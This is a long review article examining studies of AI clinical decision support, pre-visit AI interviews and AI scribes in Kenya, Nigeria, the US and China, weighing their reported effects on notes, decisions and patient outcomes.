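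AI Consult flagged the anaemia, which was missing from the diagnosis. It recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, considering iron tests, and adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, along with vomiting and a low score for streptococcal infection.

The patient could now get treatment for a problem that the clinician had missed. But iron deficiency was only one of the causes that AI Consult suggested, and the extract shows no iron test. Bacterial tonsillitis also stayed on the list, although the negative test and low score both made a streptococcal infection less likely. The clinician followed the most important part of the advice but skipped another, and the advice didn't mention the tonsillitis.

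A yellow alert can matter as much as a red one. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow alert recommending that she check his heart because his heart rate was raised. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert. She said the recommendations help her about half the time and are seldom wrong.

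### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579, so they probably swapped two digits in one of the figures.

To find errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate because they were calculated from the published reductions.

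| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

If the physicians' scores are right, AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients hardly changed either result.

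More than half of the unaided visits contained a treatment error, which is surprising. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Agreement between physicians was also low. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the physicians didn't know which group they were reading, so random disagreement can't explain why one group did better, and it would tend to obscure a real difference.

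A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. If a clinician asks about drug allergies but doesn't type the answer, the history looks incomplete. A reminder to type it can remove this "error" without changing what happened in the consultation.

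OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in a good result. OpenAI had advised Penda on the tool. It also funded the study, selected the physicians who scored the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded scoring protect against some kinds of bias, but no independent group ran the analysis.

### How clinicians' responses changed

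AI Consult also ran on the visits of clinicians who didn't have it, without showing them anything, so Penda could see what it would have flagged. This allowed a fair comparison between the two groups on a measure Penda called "left in red", the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part was still red.

At first, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Some clinicians in the AI group didn't realise that red alerts were important, and the record sometimes showed them too late. Penda fixed the delays and then began a campaign to get clinicians to respond. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached those who rarely acted on it, and managers praised those who used it well. Each clinician also learned how their left-in-red rate ranked against their colleagues'.

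The rate in the AI group dropped to 20%, while the other group stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit much of this to the campaign, but the tool became faster and more reliable at around the same time, and nobody randomised the coaching. The campaign also didn't work for everyone, as the tenth of clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse towards the end.

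The share of visits in which a first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear. The clinicians may also have learned what to type to keep the screen green, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

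Error rates differed by colour for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%, so a green tick beside the treatment plan is weak reassurance.

Responding to alerts took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group, compared with 13.0 in the other. Clinicians seem to have thought it worthwhile. All 36 in the AI group who answered a survey said AI Consult improved their care, though 21 others didn't answer.

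Enthusiasm for such tools may not last without a campaign like Penda's. Use of a similar system declined steadily during a four-week pilot in a hospital emergency department, according to *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* in Nature Medicine.

### The 2026 trial

It is unclear whether patients in the rollout did any better with AI advice. In a call eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

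Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and was published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The officers with AI Consult got no extra incentive to follow it.

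The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI. The AI group therefore had more failures in the raw count but apparently fewer after adjustment. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease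 in treatment failures".

The two can differ because the trial randomised officers instead of patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If failures are more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw count makes the AI look worse than it is. The table shows this effect with two invented clinics.

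| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse in the combined figures, because most of the AI group came from the clinic with sicker patients. The trial adjusts for differences between clinics, and also for differences between officers, which reduces the effect of a few officers with many failures.

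The adjusted figure, from the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate, but it doesn't show a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

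The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, too few to show a difference. The family physicians attributed none of them to AI Consult.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 70% higher with AI Consult. All three differences were much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

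Direct measures of care changed much less. Among patients with a fever of 38 °C or more, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI Consult and 79% without. Antibiotic use was correct in 42% of these patients with AI Consult and 46% without. Of the patients given malaria drugs, 6 of 30 in the AI group and 7 of 29 in the other group had no positive test. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and diagnoses of malnutrition in children were no more common with AI Consult.

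Officers with AI Consult classed fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%), which was the only clear difference in how the two groups managed these conditions. The researchers suggest that AI Consult had recognised some of these people as already having diabetes. Many of the comparisons involved too few patients to rule out real improvements. For correct antibiotic use, the confidence interval runs from about half to about one and a half times the odds without AI Consult.

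Spending on antibiotics was also slightly lower with AI Consult, by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment. The model cost 4 cents per patient to run, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Agweyu and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Patients were equally satisfied in both trial groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in each. During the rollout, visits with AI Consult had been over three minutes longer than those without it. Without the coaching, officers in the trial may have spent less effort on the alerts, though the two studies may also have measured time differently.

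### What officers did with a thousand red alerts

The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. The table combines these ratings, using the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

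| Physicians' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's choice judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Officers accepted 20% of the good advice if only full adherence counts, and 78% if partial adherence counts too. The trial's paper doesn't define "partly", so it's unclear whether they greatly under-used the advice. In the anaemia case, AI Consult made several recommendations, and the clinician followed one of the most important. A reviewer could call that partial adherence, but could also apply the label to a clinician who changed a single word.

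The cases in which officers did nothing are easier to interpret. They took no action on 206 pieces of good advice, and the physicians thought at most 18 of those decisions were justified. That leaves at least 188 clear cases of under-use, or about one red alert in five. In at least 446 other cases, officers partly followed good advice and the physicians thought they should have done more. Some of those omissions may have mattered a lot and others very little.

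Even the figure of 188 depends on how the physicians decided what was justified. They judged 180 of the fully followed recommendations to be justified, the same number they had rated safe and appropriate, which suggests they based the decision mostly on whether they approved of the advice. They were also working only from the record, while an officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already left the clinic.

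Officers rejected 40% of the bad advice outright, compared with 22% of the good advice. But they followed about a fifth of the advice in full, whether it was good or bad. There were only 42 pieces of bad advice, so these percentages are rough.

### Did the trial miss a benefit, or was there little to find?

The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Its designers assumed that AI Consult would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool whose advice officers were free to ignore. By a similar calculation, detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. For rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000.

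The 2025 results show how hard a benefit would be to detect. If AI Consult prevents 13% of treatment errors, and every treatment failure results from such an error, the failure rate would drop by about 13%, from 2.0% to just over 1.7%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because many patients return for reasons that no clinician could have changed, such as a virus that takes three weeks to clear. A trial designed to detect a halving of the failure rate would almost certainly miss such a small drop, so the trial neither contradicts nor confirms the 2025 study.

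Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It began in the same clinics four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some officers in the group without AI Consult had probably just used it for up to 11 weeks. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have differed less. Fourteen days is also too short to see the effects of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Patients may also return because they are unhappy with good care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

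The other possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The model reads the notes and comments on what is missing, and officers can copy its suggestions into the record. A note can therefore improve without any change in the patient's care. The University of Birmingham headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the ratings as evidence of better decisions, but the physicians rated only what the officers had recorded.

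The 2025 study contains a hint of this. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models score the notes, the models' scores showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' scores did (13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written with an LLM's feedback may be especially likely to get good scores from another LLM.

### The test in Nigeria

Only someone who has examined the patient can tell whether care improved or just the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had patients examined for this purpose at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, for their working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, which has not been peer reviewed.

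Twenty-one community health workers, who have three years of training, saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a plan in the patient record, received feedback on it from an LLM and revised it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. For ethical reasons, nobody used the health workers' plans to treat patients.

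After seeing the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw very little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that figure fell by less than one percentage point after the feedback.

There were a few small gains. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that left out care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. But the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Laboratory results were also mixed. After the feedback, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They were no better at testing the patients who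 had these conditions.

Part of the reason is that the health workers weren't good at choosing among the LLM's suggestions. They received an average of 3.75 per patient and followed about a third. They picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met the patients. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and their error rate for the revised plans was about 16 percentage points lower. The physicians who had treated the patients also found fewer errors in the revised plans, but the drop was less than 4 points and could be due to chance.

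That doesn't prove the readers were wrong. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients were also atypical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases in which the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change between the two plans.

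The Nigerian result makes it more likely that some of the improvement in Penda's notes did not reflect better care, but it can't show how much. Penda's clinical officers have a wider role than the community health workers, and they used their plans to treat real patients. They also saw the advice while the patient was in the room and could act on it at once, as Njeri did when she listened to the infant's heart. A similar test at Penda would have a second clinician examine a sample of patients straight after the visit, without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

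## How do doctors use an AI's interview with the patient before the visit?

In Nairobi and Kano, the AI commented on notes that a clinician had already written. After a pre-visit AI interview, the doctor begins the consultation with a history they did not take. Doctors are used to this because nurses and medical students also take histories, but the AI's questions may depend on its list of possible diagnoses.

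### Transcript, summary and list of diagnoses

The woman with the three-week cough might chat with an AI the evening before her visit. When it asks how the cough began, she types that it started about a week after she got new blood pressure tablets. The transcript includes that detail, but the summary might include only "dry cough for three weeks, no fever, treated for high blood pressure", and the list of possible diagnoses might start with a lingering viral cough. A doctor who received all three could work out that lisinopril was the cause, but only by reading the transcript, which is the longest.

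| What the doctor receives | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The doctor can check the patient's own words and see what the AI asked | It takes minutes to read, and it has no answers to questions the AI never asked |
| Summary | The doctor can read it in under a minute | The AI decides what to leave out, and the doctor can't see the gaps |
| List of possible diagnoses | It can bring up a forgotten condition while there is still time to ask about it | The doctor may stay too close to the first item or assume the list is complete |

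Doctors can read a summary of the AI's interview much faster than the full transcript. In *PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers played patients in 30 spoken conversations with an AI. The median conversation had 28 exchanges, and the median summary had 148 words, which a doctor could read in about 40 seconds. If each exchange came to 40 words, the transcript would take nearly five minutes to read, longer than the average consultation at the Kenyan hospital.

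The ten physicians who rated these summaries tended to find longer ones more useful, although length accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their ratings. The study is an unreviewed preprint and nobody in it was ill, so it suggests what doctors like in a summary, but not which summaries lead to correct decisions.

Where the summary appears also matters. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARElink)* (Adjei, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) describes software for managing diabetes in pregnancy, in which patients chat with an AI on WhatsApp between visits. A sidebar in the patient record summarises the recent chat, and the doctor can have the AI draft the complaint and history fields from it. In one example, a woman nine months pregnant had reported dizziness and bleeding after a fall, and the software flagged a possible emergency.

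A doctor is more likely to notice that warning in the record than in a separate document. But once the AI has filled in the history field, the next doctor to open the record may not realise that no clinician asked the questions. Adjei and colleagues describe the software but did not test how doctors use it.

### A hundred patients in Boston

From April to November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients chat with AMIE, Google's interviewing system, before urgent appointments at a primary care practice. Of these, 98 then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. AMIE asked about the problem, checked its understanding with the patient and then told the patient what the cause might be. It could not see the patient record, so it had information about a medicine only if the patient mentioned it. A physician watched every chat live in case it became unsafe.

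Research staff emailed the clinician a summary and the transcript, which included the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also drafted a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers did not show it to clinicians or patients. AMIE ran as a separate web application, and none of the material appeared in the patient record. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, only the trainee received the documents, although a senior doctor oversaw the final plan.

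Clinicians completed a survey after 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of the 60 (27%), the clinician had not had a chance to review the material before the visit. The table shows the answers from the other 44.

| Question | Yes | Neutral, unsure or no answer | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it helpful to prepare with AMIE? | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Was it harmless? | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Do you trust the information from the chat? | 64% | 34% | 2% |
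| May the chat have changed what you did? | 57% | 25% | 18% |

Clinicians thought AMIE may have changed what they did in 25 of the 98 visits. This is weak evidence of an effect on decisions, because they were judging their own behaviour, and a change could mean asking a useful extra question or ordering a pointless test. There was no survey for 38 of the visits, so any effect on those is unknown. If clinicians who skipped the survey were also less likely to have read the emails, fewer than 73% of all the clinicians read them.

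The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how the visits would have gone without AMIE. In Google's own account of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study can't support claims about how much AMIE improves on ordinary care. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of its authors worked for Google.

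### From gathering facts to verifying them

Brodeur and colleagues interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study. The clinicians compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said the summary often had more detail than a standard intake note. They also said visits moved from gathering facts to verifying them, which left more time for advice and planning. Some found it inefficient that the emails arrived outside their preparation time, because these clinicians had to review the same patient more than once.

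Verifying a history is quicker than taking one, but it tends to catch different errors. A doctor who reads "no fever" can ask the patient to confirm it, but nothing prompts the doctor to ask about a medicine the summary doesn't mention. Physicians who later reviewed the chats gave AMIE high ratings overall, but they found the past medical history inadequate in two of the 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. These gaps were rare, but a doctor who only verified the summary would probably miss them. Three of the Ontario clinicians used their mock-up in much this way.

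An AI interview can also reveal something the clinic didn't know. Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because of concerns about pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient record was not what the patient really wanted to discuss.

In interviews, five of the physicians who had watched the chats said AMIE could save time, but warned that doctors might rely on it too much and anchor on its diagnoses. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis, or came very close, in 55 of the 98 cases, so a doctor who considered only that suggestion would have been wrong in the other 43. The final diagnosis was further down AMIE's list in 33 of those cases and missing from it in 10, where a doctor who treated the list as complete would have missed it. Nobody measured how often doctors relied on AMIE in either of these ways.

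AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right, so it would not have helped doctors spot a wrong one. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that showing doctors the AI's reasoning would probably not improve their diagnoses.

The patient could also anchor on a diagnosis, because AMIE lists the possible ones at the end of the chat. A woman who has just read that acid reflux may be causing her cough might tell the doctor about her heartburn and forget to mention the new tablets. The clinicians in Boston liked the coherent stories patients told after talking to AMIE, but a story can be coherent even when it is built around a wrong diagnosis.

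### Was AMIE as good as the clinicians?

Physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' diagnoses as similar in quality, without knowing which were which. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses and, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient and look through the patient record. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the clinicians. It doesn't show how well the clinicians would have done without AMIE's list, or whether the list helped them.

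The same problem affects the measurement of AMIE's own accuracy. To establish each final diagnosis, three physicians read the patient's record eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's output. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. For example, a doctor might agree with AMIE that a patient's chest pain came from a strained muscle. If the pain then went away, the three physicians would probably accept that diagnosis, and AMIE would count as correct even if the real cause was acid reflux.

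AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those 52 cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed. Part of that difference could be due to doctors adopting its suggestions, though problems that need no test may also be easier to diagnose. AMIE was also accurate in most of the 46 confirmed cases, so doctors copying its list can't explain the whole result.

### Advice that doctors had to scroll to

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic, the AI's output appears in the patient record. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a five-minute structured chat. K Health's AI combines their answers with data from the record and gives the doctor a summary of the symptoms, a ranked list of diagnoses, and suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. The doctor sees the patient by video and can consult this material during the call.

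In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 of these visits from June and July 2024. The AI's advice and the doctor's final decisions agreed in 262 visits (56.8%). They counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the tests and any referral, so a doctor who chose the AI's antibiotic at a different dose counted as disagreeing.

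Four experienced physicians rated all the visits with disagreement and a sample of the others. The table shows the results, weighted to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI's initial advice | Doctor's final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Raters scored the AI's advice higher than the doctor's decision in 21% of visits, lower in 11%, and the same in the rest. The gap was widest for urinary symptoms, where they preferred the AI in 41% of visits and the doctor in 9%. They often criticised doctors for leaving out a test or for prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection.

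Doctors did better at avoiding needless emergency department visits and at diagnosing problems visible on video, such as a bleed on the surface of the eye. They also did better when the patient's story changed between the chat and the call. This last advantage probably applies to other pre-visit interviews, because patients may remember something new or get worse before the doctor sees them.

These results don't show that doctors often rejected good advice, because doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations during the study period, and nobody knows how often they did. In the 199 visits where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the doctor may have rejected the advice or never seen it. Where they agreed, in 262 visits, the doctor may have followed the advice or reached the same decision independently. If no doctor scrolled down, the study compared the AI with doctors working without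 its recommendations.

Doctors would have made the optimal decision in about 86% of visits, rather than the 67% they achieved, if they had read every AI recommendation and always chosen the better of its advice and their own decision. Copying the AI every time would have given 77%. The real gain would be smaller than 19 percentage points, because doctors in the experiments described earlier were far from perfect at telling good advice from bad.

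The ratings are open to doubt. The raters knew which decisions came from the AI, and in 114 of the 199 visits with disagreement, the first two raters differed so much that a third was needed. Zeltzer and colleagues also left out 133 visits in which the AI gave no recommendations because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed emergency care. Doctors may have had a bigger advantage in those visits.

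K Health funded the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and rate the visits. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic in a joint venture with the company. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation of the results.

### Fifteen seconds with a report

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, Nature Medicine) reports a randomised trial of whether a pre-visit interview by a chatbot changes the consultation that follows. The trial took place at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral. The trial assigned 2,069 people, mostly patients but also some relatives and carers, to use the chatbot, called PreA, on their own, with a helper, or not at all.

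PreA asked questions for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a referral report containing the patient's history and symptoms, one to three possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers chose the phone so that doctors couldn't paste the text into their notes. For patients who had not used PreA, the report gave only age and sex. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report, which is long enough to skim it but not to check it, and about 4 seconds on one with only age and sex.

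Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Even after the extra reading time is subtracted, the specialist saved about 65 seconds per patient, which is a lot in a four-minute consultation. The trial can't show whether the report saved the time or whether patients explained themselves faster after practising with the chatbot, because every patient who used PreA also brought a report. Separating these effects would require some patients to use the chatbot without the specialist seeing a report.

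Specialists rated the PreA reports 3.69 out of 5 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the reports with only age and sex. A report with almost any patient history would probably have scored higher than one with only age and sex.

Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. Yet Tao and colleagues found no clear difference between the notes for patients who had used PreA and the notes for those who had not, in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. A computer model did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. Tao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that specialists didn't simply adopt what the AI wrote.

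The data don't support a conclusion that strong. For patients who used PreA, Tao and colleagues compared its reports with the specialists' notes, but nearly 30% of those notes had no diagnosis. When the specialist did record one, it agreed with PreA's report more than 90% of the time. Nobody had recorded what the specialists thought before they read the report, so they may have agreed with it because they copied it, because the cases were easy, or both. Tao and colleagues also counted a diagnosis as agreement if it matched any acceptable alternative in the report. This definition is much looser than the one used at Cedars-Sinai, so the two agreement rates aren't comparable.

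The trial's main outcomes were consultation length and doctors' and patients' ratings, so it doesn't show whether diagnoses were more or less accurate in the shorter consultations.

### When the advice comes through the patient

AI advice can influence doctors who never see it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered a randomly chosen group of patients an AI chatbot to use before the appointment. The chatbot did not produce reports for doctors. Chen and colleagues explain its effects by what patients knew and asked for in the consultation.

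The chatbot recommended tests more readily than medicines. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time it discussed them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued. A developer could be liable if a recommended drug harms someone, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

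Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction, as the table shows.

| | Patients not offered the chatbot | Change among all patients offered it | Estimated change among patients who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. The estimates in the last column are the overall change divided by that 17%, which assumes that the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. The study compared patients of the same doctors, so differences between doctors can't explain the result.

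The changes came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were largely absent among those who emphasised the doctor's authority. Doctors didn't change their practice more generally. They treated patients without the chatbot as other doctors did, and the differences disappeared once the experiment ended.

It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement, but Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that some patients went without a drug they needed. Patients who were offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though that difference could be due to chance. In surveys, they were less satisfied with the visit and less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

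This influence would be hard to find in a patient record. A log of views would show that the doctor opened no AI output, and the doctor might note only that the patient preferred to avoid antibiotics. The doctor might not know that an AI was involved, and so would have no reason to ask about its output.

Prescribing and testing changed much more among patients who used the chatbot in this experiment than Tao and colleagues could detect among patients who used PreA. One reason may be that PreA was designed to recommend treatments as well as tests, so it may not have discouraged medicines in the same way. Another is that Tao and colleagues used notes that were often incomplete to look for changes. The results are compatible, but they suggest that the effect of a pre-visit conversation depends heavily on what the AI tends to recommend.

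*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured an earlier step, whether patients feel ready for the visit. The study ran from November 2025 to May 2026 and analysed conversations that 802 American adults had in Google's health app. Some patients used an AI that guided them through a fixed series of steps and ended with a summary and a list of questions for the doctor. Others used a plain chatbot built on the same model, and no one prepared without AI.

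The AI prepared the patient and was not designed to take a history for the doctor. The treating doctor would have learned about the conversation only from what the patient said or chose to show. Tan and colleagues note that a tool meant to give doctors a detailed history might have to ask more questions.

After the conversation, 74% of patients who used the guided version said they felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain chatbot. They were also more confident about what to ask (81% against 67%). But patients' ratings had no clear relationship with independent clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient can feel well prepared after a poor conversation.

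There is very little information about the visits themselves. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported seeing a clinician. Of the 46 who had used the guided version, 33 had raised the topics they prepared, as had 9 of the 13 who had used the plain chatbot. The study, which Google funded and ran, collected no data on what the doctors decided.

An experiment registered for 2026 will test more directly whether doctors use or resist AI advice that a patient brings. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, plan to send doctors actors who pose as patients and bring diagnostic suggestions from an AI. Because the actors aren't ill, such an experiment could include wrong suggestions without putting a patient at risk.

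## Do doctors catch errors in notes that an AI drafts from the consultation?

Doctors change most AI scribes' drafts before signing them, but studies have usually counted either the errors in the drafts or the doctors' edits, and neither count shows how many errors remain in the signed notes. Doctors often receive the draft as the patient is leaving, or later, so they have to check it largely from memory. With a pre-visit AI summary, they can still ask the patient about anything they doubt.

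### From the conversation to the signed note

The scribe works from a recording of the consultation, so it misses anything that nobody says aloud. If a patient points to a sore elbow, the recording contains only "it hurts here". Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some had started describing rashes and examination findings aloud so that the tool would pick them up. Interpreters can also introduce errors. In simulated visits reported in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter mistakes into the note, and another carried 12.

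Software then turns the recording into a transcript, and it may mishear words or confuse speakers. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). A doctor would notice that at once, but mistakes are harder to spot when the result is another real medicine. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine. At Irvine, one draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own.

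Next, an LLM writes the note, and it can leave out something important. One scribe that Fox and colleagues tested repeatedly dropped the diagnosis that the clinician had just explained to the patient. The LLM can also invent findings. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and one recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The LLM can remove doubt as well. An Irvine clinician said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive."

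Finally, the doctor edits the draft and signs it. From then on, other clinicians will read it as the doctor's own account.

In an invented example, a doctor tells the woman with the three-week cough, "It might be the lisinopril. We'll change it, and if you're still coughing in a month, we'll look for something else." The recording and transcript are accurate, but the AI drafts "Cough due to lisinopril. Lisinopril stopped." The doctor reads the draft two patients later, remembers suspecting lisinopril, sees the drug's name and signs the note.

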